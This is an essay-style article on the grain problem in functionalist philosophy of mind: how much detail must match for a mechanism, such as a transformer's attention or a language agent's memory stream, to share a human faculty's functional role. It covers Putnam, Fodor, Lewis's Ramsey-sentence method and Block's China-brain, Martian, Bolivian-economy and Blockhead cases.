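# The grain problem: how much detail must match before a mechanism shares a mental faculty's functional role

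## What sharing a functional role means, and why detail matters

The grain problem in the philosophy of mind is the question of how much detail two systems must share to count as having the same mental state or faculty. A faculty is a standing capacity, such as memory or attention, while a state is something a mind is in at a time, such as a pain or a belief. The problem arises within functionalism, the view that a mental state or faculty is what it is because of what it does. Functionalists must still decide how closely to describe what it does, and their decision can determine whether an octopus, a computer program or an imagined extraterrestrial has memory at all. The question goes back to arguments in the 1960s over whether mental states are brain states, and it has since become a practical one for researchers who compare neural networks with people.

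Engineers use the word "attention" for one component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, while psychologists use it for what lets a person follow one conversation in a noisy room. Both fit the coarse description "gives some information more weight", and Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, count this selective weighting as a real similarity. But Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, describes a human visual system of limited capacity, in which objects compete for processing and the viewer's goals help control the selection. In some search tasks, each extra object adds 10 to 50 milliseconds. A transformer with enough computing power can process every part of its input in parallel. Its weights must add up to one, which creates a kind of competition, but control by goals is harder to find. According to *The Giant Hippocampus*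 (2026), the plain version of the mechanism has no separate control circuit and ranks relations within the same operation that retrieves the information. Adding these details to the description makes it doubtful that the same two mechanisms match.

### Roles and realisers

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) introduces functionalism with the example of a mousetrap. Anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap, and it can be made of almost any material. Similarly, if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything with that function in a suitable system counts as memory. The system matters because a mental state, unlike a mousetrap, functions through its relations to other mental states.

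A device with inner states makes a better model. In *What Is Functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block (2007) uses a Coke machine that takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). If a Coke costs ten cents, the machine needs two states, and a small table can describe its whole behaviour.

| | A nickel goes in | A dime goes in |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | No output; machine moves to State 2 | Coke; machine stays in State 1 |
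| State 2 | Coke; machine moves to State 1 | Coke and a nickel in change; machine moves to State 1 |

State 2 is in effect the machine's record that it has already taken five cents. Its functional role is its pattern of causes, effects and interactions with the other state. A nickel inserted in State 1 puts the machine in State 2, which changes what the next coin does. The realiser is the physical thing that plays this role in a particular machine, perhaps a lever's position in an old one and a charge in a chip in a newer one. Block notes that the two states can have any nature, so long as they connect with each other, the coins and the drinks in the right way. He adds that no functionalist would say a Coke machine has desires; the claim about minds concerns a far more complex table.

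Philosophers usually use pain as their mental example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, where no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. If the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres plays this role in people, then C-fibre firing realises pain in humans. A Martian in a silicon state that plays the same role would also be in pain.

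Several items in that account are themselves mental states, which distinguishes functionalism from behaviourism. Behaviourists had identified mental states with dispositions to behave. Hilary Putnam objected by imagining a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have exactly the same dispositions to behave as people who don't. A functionalist can accept this case, because the actors may still have the belief and the desire that belong to the inner part of the role. So matching outward behaviour is not the same as matching the role, and it is not a reliable sign of it either.

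Functionalists also disagree over what the word "pain" names. Some identify pain with the property of being in some state that plays the role. Others identify it with whatever state plays the role, so that human pain would be C-fibre firing and Martian pain something else. The choice affects what one can say about how pain causes wincing, but both views face the grain problem, since both must describe the role before they can say which property or state pain is.

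### Why Putnam and Fodor preferred roles to brain states

In the 1960s functionalism was a rival to the identity theory, on which each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state, as water is H2O. Putnam argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, and that their brains are unlikely to be in the same kind of state when they are. If the identity theory is true, all of these animals, and any extraterrestrial capable of pain, must share a single physical state whenever they are in pain. The theory applies to every psychological state, so a single one that a mammal and an octopus have in common, but with a different physical basis in each, would refute it.

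The argument rests on multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different systems can realise the same kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists the usual candidates for realising pain: the brain states of different animals, electronic states in a suitably programmed computer and the green slime of imaginary aliens. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as an example of a faculty. The hippocampus supports memory in people, while the mushroom bodies, a very different structure, support it in bees. Silicon implants might one day support it too.

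Jerry Fodor's reasons had more to do with explanation. In his 1968 example, a psychologist explains forgetting by the decay of a "memory trace", a process that stress and emotion affect in distinctive ways. A neural process counts as trace decay if it plays that role, much as an organ counts as a heart if it circulates the blood. In 1974 Fodor extended the point to every science above basic physics. If the kinds that psychologists or economists study cut across physical kinds, their explanations will not reduce to physical ones. Psychologists could then keep their own vocabulary however far neuroscience advances.

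Some philosophers now doubt that multiple realization is as common as this argument assumes. One disputed case concerns ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see to some extent, which suggests that two kinds of tissue can realize the same faculty. Sceptics reply that they saw much worse than normal ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. The faculty may therefore have differed somewhat from normal sight, and the tissue may have been partly similar to visual cortex. Deciding whether this is multiple realization requires knowing how impaired vision can be and still count as sight, and how closely tissue can resemble visual cortex and still count as a different realizer. The thesis of multiple realizability doesn't answer these questions, because it is only the claim that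 some physical differences make no difference to the mental kind, without specifying how many or which.

### Grain, liberalism and chauvinism

Grain is the amount of detail in a description of a role, from coarse (little) to fine (much). In the Coke machine example, the choice of grain changes which systems share the machine's role. "Takes money and hands over a drink" fits the machine, but it also fits a barman and a machine that accepts only dimes. The table fits both the lever version and the chip version but excludes the dime-only machine, which has no state for a half-paid drink. If the description also includes the time the lever takes to drop, it excludes the chip version too. All these descriptions are true of the original machine, and it isn't obvious what about the machine could make one of them the description of its role.

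Too coarse a grain leads to liberalism, the error of attributing a mental state or faculty to systems that lack it. Too fine a grain leads to chauvinism, the error of denying a mental state or faculty to systems that have it, because they differ from us. Both labels come from Block, who used cases as odd as the economy of Bolivia to support the charge of liberalism. The identity theory can be seen as chauvinist, since it ties a human state to human tissue. Either error is hard to correct because the detail that excludes a spurious case may also exclude a genuine one.

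Researchers sometimes choose a coarse grain on purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people. It defines each of ten faculties by what a system can accomplish, leaving open how the system does it. Memory, for instance, is the ability to store and retrieve information over time, and a system is rated by the percentage of a human sample it outperforms. This grain is sensible for measuring capability, but a system could reach the 99th percentile for memory and still share very little of the role that human memory plays among a person's other states.

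### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a program that computes with many simple units. A typical unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds the results and passes on a number called its activation. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. Training adjusts the connection strengths to improve the network's outputs. In ordinary use, the strengths then stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so looking for the mechanism that realises a functional role in a network means looking at patterns of activation and the connections that produce them.

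A transformer is a network built around exchanges of information within a sequence. It takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The attention operation computes three more vectors from each of these: a query, a key and a value. The more closely one token's query matches another token's key, the more the second token's value contributes to the first token's new vector. Zhao and colleagues give the standard formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns each token's matching scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, and a further step transforms each token's vector separately. A language model uses the final vectors to assign a probability to every possible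 next token, adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

Comparisons between transformers and the brain depend on how much detail has to match. In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) map the parts of a transformer onto the cortical column, a small vertical unit of the brain's cortex. For example, long-range feedback from other areas corresponds to the queries, and a pathway from the column's fourth layer to its second and third carries the values. They offer the mapping as a hypothesis that becomes possible at "an appropriate level of abstraction". They acknowledge that it leaves out the exact equations, the discrete tokens and the one-way flow of a standard transformer pass, whereas the cortex is full of feedback. A neuroscientist who thinks feedback is essential to what a column does could accept every fact they cite and still reject the mapping.

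### Two other grain problems

Philosophers also use the name "grain problem" for two other difficulties. One, raised by Wilfrid Sellars, concerns the smoothness of experienced colour. A pink ice cube looks pink in every region, however small, yet physicists describe it as a system of colourless particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he held that every property of such a system must consist in the properties and relations of its parts. Being a ladder, for example, consists in the shapes of the rungs and frame and how they fit together, but pinkness doesn't seem to be that kind of property. Locating the pink in the perceiver's brain instead doesn't help, because the brain consists of particles too. Sellars concluded that physics would have to expand to include new basic entities for the sensory qualities. "Grain" in his argument refers to the graininess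 of matter, so describing a functional role in more or less detail would not solve his problem.

A more closely related grain problem arises in evolutionary psychology, which explains mental mechanisms as solutions to problems our ancestors faced. Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths asked in 1999 whether choosing a mate is one such problem or many. It includes finding someone of the opposite sex, someone with good reproductive prospects and someone likely to be a good parent, and judging reproductive prospects can be divided further into judging youth, health and status. If no level has priority, pairing one problem with one mechanism looks arbitrary. Atkinson and Wheeler (2003) add, in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning*, that mental traits can also be divided into smaller traits, so the level of description for the traits has to be matched to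 the level for the problems.

A trait's evolved function depends on its history, while its functional role, in the sense used here, is what it does now. One difficulty applies to both. Atkinson and Wheeler discuss identifying the mechanism first and letting it fix the grain of the problem. They point out that this is circular if the problem is supposed to explain the mechanism. Someone who defines the role of memory by looking at the human brain, and then asks which other systems share that role, similarly risks settling the answer in advance.

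### Roles and consciousness

Whether a machine shares the functional role of human memory is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Block thinks the major weakness of functionalism is that something could conceivably have all the causes and effects of pain without being a pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism reports significant scepticism about whether any functional theory captures the felt quality of colours, pains and other sensations. A person who shares that doubt can still ask whether a bee or a network has memory, at least if a system can store and retrieve information without feeling anything.

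The two questions are connected only if consciousness has its own functional role. Functionalists about consciousness think it does, so they face the grain problem again, because they must say how closely a system has to match that role before it has experiences. On the opposite view, a system could match a person in every role, at any level of detail, and whether it feels anything would still be an open question.

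## Writing down a faculty's role

To compare a machine's memory with a person's, we need to state what memory does in words that could be true of either. The statement can't assume that we already know which machines "memory" and other mental words apply to, since that is the point in dispute. The philosopher David Lewis avoided this problem by adapting a technique of the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Lewis introduces the method with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

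### The Ramsey-Lewis method

A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. He says that, among other things, Y set a time bomb in the attic and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. His listeners have never heard these names, but they can follow him without an explanation because each name stands for whoever did what the story says that person did. He could equally have begun, "There are three people such that...". If Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, are the only three people who fit the story, then X is Plum.

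Lewis treats mental words like the detective's names. "Pain" and "desire" are the new terms, and words for stimuli, bodily movements and causation are the old terms that people already understood. He hypothesizes that mental words mean what they would have meant if someone had invented them in this way, though he doesn't think anyone did.

The method has three steps:

1. Collect the theory, T, by joining all the relevant claims about mental states, their causes and their effects into one long sentence.
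2. Replace each mental term with a variable, using the same variable wherever the same term occurs.
3. Put "there are x₁ to xₙ such that" at the front. The result is the theory's Ramsey sentence.

Adding a clause about a particular system gives a definition of each mental state:

**y is in state i if and only if there are x₁ to xₙ such that T(x₁, ..., xₙ), and y is in xᵢ.**

Here y is the system, which might be a person, a bee or a computer, and n is the number of mental terms in the theory. The variables x₁ to xₙ stand for kinds of state, one for each term. T(x₁, ..., xₙ) is the theory with those variables in place of the mental terms, so it describes how the states affect one another and connect with inputs and outputs. The index i picks out the term being defined, and xᵢ is the variable that replaces it.

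In a deliberately silly example of Block's, the whole theory is that pinpricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Then y is in pain if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that pinpricks cause x₁, x₁ causes loud noises and x₂, x₂ causes brow wrinkling, and y is in x₁. This definition still uses the words "pinpricks" and "brow" but no longer uses "pain" or "worry". In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block remarks of a very similar theory that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that satisfied the definition and felt nothing. As with the Coke machine, functionalists can reply that their claim concerns a much richer theory.

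Leaving out worry and mentioning only pinpricks, noises and brows would be a return to behaviourism, and it would fail for most mental states. Block points out that someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she doesn't mistake it for a tube of axle grease and doesn't care more about losing weight. Her desire has no typical behaviour apart from her beliefs and other desires, so a description of its role has to include them. It can do this without circularity by replacing the names of mental states with variables. Only the inputs and outputs are then named directly, and functionalists disagree about whether to describe them as objects and movements or as nerve signals.

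### Memory as a list of clauses

A small theory of human memory might contain the following clauses, which run from coarse to fine:

1. An experience leaves a stored trace.
2. A suitable cue retrieves what the trace stores.
3. What the system retrieves joins with its desires to guide action.
4. Traces fade on a typical curve, quickly at first and then more slowly.
5. The system remembers items that it generated itself better than items that it only received (psychologists call this the generation effect).
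6. Recalling one item favours the recall of its neighbours in time.

The clauses on storage, retrieval and action contain the mental terms experience, trace, recollection and desire. Replacing them with x₁ to x₄ gives this definition: y holds a memory if and only if there are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ such that signals at the sensors cause x₁; x₁ causes x₂, which lasts after x₁ has ended; a cue acting on x₂ causes x₃; x₃ and x₄ together cause movements; and y is in x₂. A system can have the faculty of memory while storing nothing, so a definition of the faculty omits the final condition and requires instead that the system be organised so that its states would interact in these ways.

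The remaining clauses compare one remembered item with another, which a single on-off state x₂ can't express. Lewis faces the same problem with belief, since there are as many beliefs as there are things to believe. He treats belief as one state that relates a person to a proposition, much as temperature relates an object to a number. A trace can likewise relate a system to an item, and the theory can then include claims about which items are remembered longest and which are recalled together.

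Because "and" joins the six clauses, deleting some from the end makes the role coarser. More systems may then qualify, and every system that already qualified still does. If only the storage clause remains, a security camera qualifies, because light at its sensor causes a signal that leaves a recording. Restoring the clauses on retrieval and action excludes the camera, but a heating controller that learns a household's habits may still qualify. Each arrival home leaves a record, the time of day retrieves it, and the record combines with a target temperature to switch on the boiler. The clause on forgetting excludes the controller unless its records fade at the right rate. The last two clauses come from experiments in which people learned lists, and it is unclear what would satisfy them in an animal that learns no lists.

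A clause can also become coarser without being removed, as when "fade on a typical curve" becomes "fade". But sometimes neither of two descriptions is coarser than the other. For example, "stores, retrieves and guides action" and "stores, retrieves and fades" each admit systems that the other excludes.

The controller's target temperature passes as a desire only because the list says so little about desires. A fuller theory would add that desires interact with beliefs about how to satisfy them, so it would also include the role of belief. A description of memory can therefore be too coarse because it leaves out details about other states.

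### Common sense or scientific psychology

Common-sense functionalism takes its clauses from everyday knowledge of the mind. Lewis would collect all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and responses cause one another, along with others such as "toothache is a kind of pain". He admits only what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. This would allow something like the clauses on storage, retrieval and action, and the claim that memories fade, but not the shape of the curve or the last two clauses. Psychofunctionalism takes its clauses from scientific psychology and could include all six. The choice between them therefore partly determines the grain.

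Common sense doesn't fully specify a faculty's role, partly because philosophers disagree about what a platitude is. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* describes views ranging from a broad one, on which the platitudes about belief are all the sentences about belief that we accept, to a strict one that includes only those a speaker must accept to count as understanding the word. The strict standard may leave very little, which *Platitudes and Metaphysics* illustrates with the question of what anyone has to believe to apply the word "cat" competently. Common sense also changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it can absorb scientific ideas, and that parts of Freud's theory once seemed to belong to it.

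Common-sense functionalists usually claim to analyse what mental words mean, whereas psychofunctionalists offer a scientific hypothesis about what mental states are. Psychofunctionalists can separate conditions that common sense tends to conflate, such as depression, sadness and listlessness, and can drop a state such as hysteria if there is no evidence for it. But if their definitions move far enough from everyday beliefs, critics will object that the definitions no longer describe the same states.

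Psychofunctionalists must also decide whose psychology to use. If they use human psychology, any creature with a different one lacks our mental states by definition. Block considers a "universal psychology" that would cover every creature with a mind, but researchers would first need a way to tell which creatures have minds. They might start with creatures that intuitively have minds and revise as they went, as other sciences do. Block thinks we can't yet know whether this would work.

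### Belief in language agents

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether language agents have beliefs and desires. The choice of theory affects the answer. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that lets it observe, remember and plan. Their main examples are characters that researchers created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character's observations go into a text file called the memory stream. The language model rates the entries for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. One character, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

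Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its memory stream that states what the agent believes, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence that begins "You desire that". Whether the sentences are beliefs depends on the theory that defines the role.

| What makes a state a belief | Verdict on language agents |
|---|---|
| Dispositions to act and to enter other mental states | They have beliefs |
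| Behaviour that makes sense as that of a rational believer | They have beliefs |
| Dispositions that include conscious experience | Borderline at best, if they aren't conscious |
| Representations that have meaning, cause behaviour and mostly fit common-sense generalisations | They have beliefs |
| Lewis's platitudes | They have beliefs |
| An empirical theory of human cognition (psychofunctionalism) | They may not have beliefs |

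Lewis's theory and psychofunctionalism are both functionalist theories that use Ramsey sentences, but they favor opposite answers about whether the agents have beliefs and desires. The agents easily fit the platitudes in Lewis's theory because their designers intended the text files to work roughly as common sense supposes beliefs and desires do. Psychofunctionalism also considers the agents' internal workings, which differ greatly from a person's.

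Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't list the platitudes and check the agents against each one, and their doubt on the psychofunctionalist's behalf rests on the general difference between the agents and people. A reply, *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025), argues that a careful look at the agents' behaviour and architecture raises doubts about whether they have the relevant mental states. To settle the matter even for common-sense functionalism, someone would have to write down the platitudes and test the agents against them.

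The two verdicts might also both be right. Dewhurst argues in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* that everyday psychology describes the coarse-grained behaviour of whole persons, while neuroscience classifies the fine-grained mechanisms that produce it. If he is right, "the agent believes the party is on Friday" could be a good everyday description of an agent with nothing resembling the mechanism of human belief.

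### All of the clauses or most of them

If a system had to satisfy every clause, one false platitude would mean that nobody had ever had a memory. Lewis therefore replaces the simple list with "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them". If there are six clauses and "most" means at least four, a system qualifies by satisfying any of the fifteen possible sets of four. Similarly, if the detective says Y was in the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37, his story isn't strictly true of anyone, but "Y" still names Peacock. Lewis's general rule is that a theory's terms name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. He concedes that nearness is hard to analyse.

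Counting clauses also treats them as equally important. The heating controller satisfies only the clauses on storage, retrieval and action. An imaginary computer model that reproduces human recall of word lists perfectly, but has no desires and takes no action, satisfies every clause except the one on action. One scoring scheme might give every clause one point and set the pass mark at four. Another might give four points each to storage, retrieval and action and one point to each of the rest, with a pass mark of twelve.

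| | One point per clause (pass mark 4) | Extra weight on storage, retrieval and action (pass mark 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Heating controller | 3, fails | 12, passes |
| Model of word recall | 5, passes | 11, fails |

The verdicts swap although neither machine has changed. These weights are arbitrary, but the method doesn't supply better ones. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* describes this kind of weighting as "more of an art than a science". A researcher can at least set the weights before examining the candidate, so that a preferred verdict doesn't influence the choice.

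### Holism

One Ramsey sentence defines all the mental states in a theory T together, so changing one clause changes every role. If psychologists correct the clause about the forgetting curve, the role of desire changes too, even though that clause doesn't mention desire, because the definition of desire contains the whole of T. This is the holism worry, and it makes a fine grain very demanding. If T covers the whole mind, a machine could match every clause about memory and still not share our faculty of memory because its hunger worked differently.

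Lewis accepts that mental terms "stand or fall together" and draws a strange conclusion from it. Suppose the theory absolutely requires that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are. If someone's "belief" state then occurred without the "pain" state, their states would no longer satisfy the theory, and they would be in no mental state at all. Lewis neither endorses nor rejects the assumption behind this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists more ordinary consequences: animals without our more articulate beliefs couldn't share our pains, and cultural differences in reasoning might prevent people from sharing mental states.

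One reply is that a system need only satisfy the theory approximately, so a small correction to the forgetting curve leaves everyone's desires unchanged. This is plausible for small differences, but it requires a measure of nearness, which raises the problem of weights again. Another reply is to define each state by only the part of the theory that is especially relevant to it. Memory would then depend on the clauses about memory and a few about neighbouring states, and a difference in hunger would no longer matter. But it is hard to separate what is essential to a state from what merely happens to be true of it, and philosophers influenced by W. V. Quine doubt that there is a principled way to do this. Comparing memory alone still requires some such subset, and the heating controller shows the risk of making it too small.

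### When the faculty's boundaries are in dispute

A list of clauses is useful only if the clauses describe one faculty, and for attention this is doubtful. In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) list the abilities that go under the name, including searching for a target, ignoring misleading information, doing several tasks at once, combining the features of one event and concentrating over a long period. They think it highly unlikely that one set of mechanisms is responsible for all of these. If so, the clauses for attention don't describe a single faculty, and satisfying most of them wouldn't show that a machine has one.

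Hommel and colleagues also complain that psychologists use "attention" both for the effect they want to explain, where one event influences a decision more than another does, and for the mechanism that produces it. A list of clauses for the effect would be much coarser than a list for the mechanism, and a neural network could match one without matching the other. They recommend dropping the term as a label for a single system and studying particular selection processes instead. According to the programme for the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* (2024) symposium, work on attention continues as strongly as ever, with little response to such criticism.

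Memory has similar problems. The psychologist Endel Tulving described episodic memory, which lets people re-experience their own past, as a specialised system that only humans have. In *Eliminating episodic memory*, Andonovski and colleagues (2024) examine whether this widely used category corresponds to a real category in nature. In *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*, Camillo describes a related dispute about whether remembering an event and imagining one differ in kind or only in degree. Even the clause about a stored trace can be challenged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory, evidence that people partly construct their memories has intensified debate about whether remembering depends on traces.

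Brain imaging hasn't settled how to divide the faculties. Dewhurst discusses the left posterior lateral fusiform, a brain region that studies have linked to reading words, processing the visual attributes of animals, and handling information from sight and touch. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed giving it a single function, "sensorimotor integration", which covers all of these. Critics objected to the grain of this description, saying the label is too broad to explain anything.

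In these circumstances it helps to write separate lists for narrower capacities, such as visual search or recall of word lists, and compare each one. A broad definition can still be useful as a hypothesis. Colaço (2022), in *What Counts as a Memory?*, discusses definitions of memory that cover both human recollection and phenomena in worms and sea snails. Some critics say that these definitions include things that aren't memory, or show that memory isn't a natural category. Colaço answers that they overlook that a definition can be treated as a hypothesis. A researcher can then group the worm with the human provisionally and revise the grouping if the two have too little in common. If rival definitions remain, the researcher can make the comparison under each one. "The network stores and retrieves information but does not re-experience its past" is more informative than "the network has memory",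 and people who disagree about what memory is can still agree on it.

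## Descriptions that are too coarse or too fine

A list of clauses can contain too little detail or too much, even when it covers only a narrow capacity. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argues that functionalists have no evident way to avoid both errors. His argument has seven steps:

1. Functionalists take their description of mental roles either from common sense or from human psychology.
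2. Common-sense roles are so coarse that a body controlled by the whole population of China could fill them.
3. We have reason to doubt that this system has a mind, and especially that it feels anything, and no independent reason to think that it does. Common-sense roles are therefore too liberal.
4. Roles taken from human psychology exclude Martians who live and talk much as we do but process information differently.
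5. Such Martians could clearly think. Roles taken from human psychology are therefore chauvinist.
6. Both kinds of functionalist must also describe a mind's inputs and outputs. Physical descriptions exclude creatures with unfamiliar bodies, and purely abstract ones admit a national economy.
7. So no description on offer avoids both liberalism and chauvinism.

Block treats this as a challenge rather than a refutation. He asks functionalists which inputs and outputs all creatures with minds could share, just as functionalists had asked identity theorists which physical state all creatures in pain could share. He accepts that a universal psychology, if one is possible, would remove the difficulty about Martians.

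### A body run by the population of China

Block describes a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. The sensory nerves end at a bank of lights, the motor nerves start from a set of buttons, and a crowd of little men follow a table like the Coke machine's, but much larger. Each man is responsible for one square of the table. When a card on the wall shows state G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Block then replaces the men with the billion people of China, who communicate by two-way radio and see the current state displayed on satellites. An hour of this is enough, because a system's organisation at any moment consists in how it would respond to any input in any state, not just in what it actually does.

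If your mental states are the states in your table, this system has all of them, including your pains. Many people find that incredible. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, attribute this reaction to the system's size. An intelligent microbe travelling through a human brain would see only widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, and it might wrongly conclude that there was no intelligence around it. Other critics object that the system would be too slow. Block replies that we might one day meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only by time-lapse photography. He also considers the objection that a lump of grey tissue is no more plausible as a thing that has feelings than a crowd of people is. He answers that we know brains can have experiences because we have brains and have experiences, but we don't know that crowds can.

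Putnam had tried to exclude similar cases in 1967. He stipulated that no creature capable of pain divides into parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires, so that a swarm of bees couldn't count as a single sufferer. In Block's counterexample, tiny people fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons so skilfully that the ships behave like ordinary matter. A settler in their part of the universe eats and breathes this matter until it makes up most of her body. Block thinks she could still feel pain, even though she now consists largely of thinking beings.

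The settler's neurons and psychology work as they always did, whereas the China system differs from us in both. Block suggests that our doubts about the system partly reflect a reasonable belief that minds depend on one or the other. He admits that our intuitions are less clear about an intermediate case, in which each of a billion little men simulates one of your neurons. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson defend this neuron-by-neuron version, which requires a much finer match than the one Block originally attacked, so someone could accept their version and still reject his original China system.

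The case is also a stronger objection to functionalism about experience than to functionalism about thought. Block concedes that if the little men reproduced human psychology, and not merely the roles that common sense describes, the system would have some mental states. If psychologists discovered that remembering something consists in storing a sentence-like item that expresses what is remembered, and one of the men stored such an item, we might have reason to think that the system remembers. We would have no similar reason to think that it feels pain, unless feeling is also a matter of processing information. The China system therefore gives little reason to require a fine grain for memory, unless one counts experience as part of remembering.

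### Martians who think differently

Block's Martians read our novels, enjoy our films and contribute to our scientific journals. Then psychologists from the two planets compare notes and find that humans and Martians differ as if two engineers had made opposite choices at every stage. One brain uses a great deal of memory to save on computation, and the other does the reverse. One draws its inferences from many axioms and few rules, the other from few axioms and many rules. Block grants that some ways of completing the story would leave it unclear whether Martians have minds. In many others, he thinks, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they think, want and enjoy things. (Mark Sprevak later adapted the Martians to an argument about memory outside the head.)

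The Martians and the first China system both match us only at a coarse grain, but Block trusts the match only in the Martians' case. His reason is that people built the China system to imitate us, whereas nobody built the Martians for that purpose. The China system's imitation of us is therefore weak evidence of a mind, and differences in its inner workings are grounds for doubt. The same caution applies to a language model, since its training rewards it for producing text like ours. This argument concerns how we find out whether something has a mind, and it leaves open how much detail the role itself contains.

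A common-sense functionalist can accept that the Martians have mental states. A psychofunctionalist can do so by keeping only the clauses that humans and Martians share, such as "draws inferences", and dropping others, such as "uses few axioms". The resulting description is coarser but still more detailed than the common-sense one. This approach also requires a way to tell which parts of human psychology are dispensable without actual Martians for comparison.

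### Inputs and outputs

Ramsey sentences name inputs and outputs directly, and Block finds a fault in each way of describing them.

| How the functionalist describes inputs and outputs | Block's objection |
|---|---|
| As nerve signals | Excludes creatures and machines without neurons |
| As light, sound and movements of arms and legs | Excludes snake-like thinkers and creatures that communicate by magnetic fields |
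| As a list of each species' own inputs and outputs | Doesn't explain what the species have in common, and omits merely possible ones |
| As actions, such as "punching the offending person" | Uses the mental vocabulary that functionalists set out to define |
| Only as "input 1", "output 1" and so on | Admits the economy of Bolivia |

In the Bolivian case, a wealthy sheikh gains control of the country's finances and arranges them so that their inputs, states and outputs relate to one another as his own do. He may use any economic quantities, including the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. On the abstract description, the economy now shares all his mental states. Block takes it as given throughout the debate that the economy has no mental states.

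He argues that no physical description of inputs and outputs could escape the problem. A badly burned woman, for example, might be able to communicate only through her brain waves, by thinking an exciting thought for a dot and a dull one for a dash. Others might reply with bursts of electrical activity that affect her brain directly. Her brain would then be part of her input and output equipment. If functionalists are right that mental states have no physical description that fits every creature, then neither do inputs and outputs that depend on those states.

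Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson answer the Bolivian case by requiring inputs and outputs to have some natural connection with what the mental states are about. The sheikh's belief that it is raining is normally caused by rain and leads him to go indoors, but the matching quantity in the economy has no such connection with rain. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, similarly suggests that the problem may be manageable if the translation between the environment and a system's inputs is relatively straightforward. "Natural" and "straightforward" are vague, but they separate the Bolivian case from that of the burned woman. Her code carries information about what she wants to say, whereas the sheikh chooses his quantities only to complete a pattern.

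Paralysis raises a different difficulty because a paralysed person has beliefs without the movements that usually express them. Sydney Shoemaker suggested that a brain's states should count if the brain could, without internal change, become part of a normal body in which those states played the usual roles. Block finds this promising but points out that we can't work out from common sense what would count as an internal change, so the proposal would have to draw on science.

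Block was asking for one description that fits all possible minds. To compare a network's memory with a person's, a researcher needs only a translation between the inputs and outputs of those two systems. If she settles the translation before she looks at the inner states, she can't do what the sheikh does and adjust it afterwards to produce a match.

### Blockhead

Whereas the Bolivian economy has the right pattern of inner states but the wrong connections to the world, another system might have the right behaviour but the wrong inner states. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every string of sentences that two people could type in that time in which one party's replies make sense. They might base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types sentence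 A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the questioner answers with C, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence.

The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers supplied all the wit in its conversation. Nobody could build it, since by one rough estimate it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block needs it to be possible only in principle, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly.

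Philosophers now use the name Blockhead for a version with a body. Our senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so a large enough table could cover a whole life. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine a table with 150 years' worth of possible inputs to a man called Jones and his response to each. Jones's Blockhead twin looks up each response in the table and so behaves exactly as Jones would in any situation. This case concerns thought, not experience. They observe that intelligence has no special feeling of its own and seems more closely tied to performance than other mental traits are. If matching performance isn't enough for intelligence, it is unlikely to be enough for any other mental trait.

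To explain the verdict, Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant but no evidence that he is good at chess. Such cases lead many philosophers to require the right internal processing as well as the right behaviour. This requirement can be quite weak. Block says only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligence, so his Martians are still intelligent. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness", but admits he can't say much about what this is.

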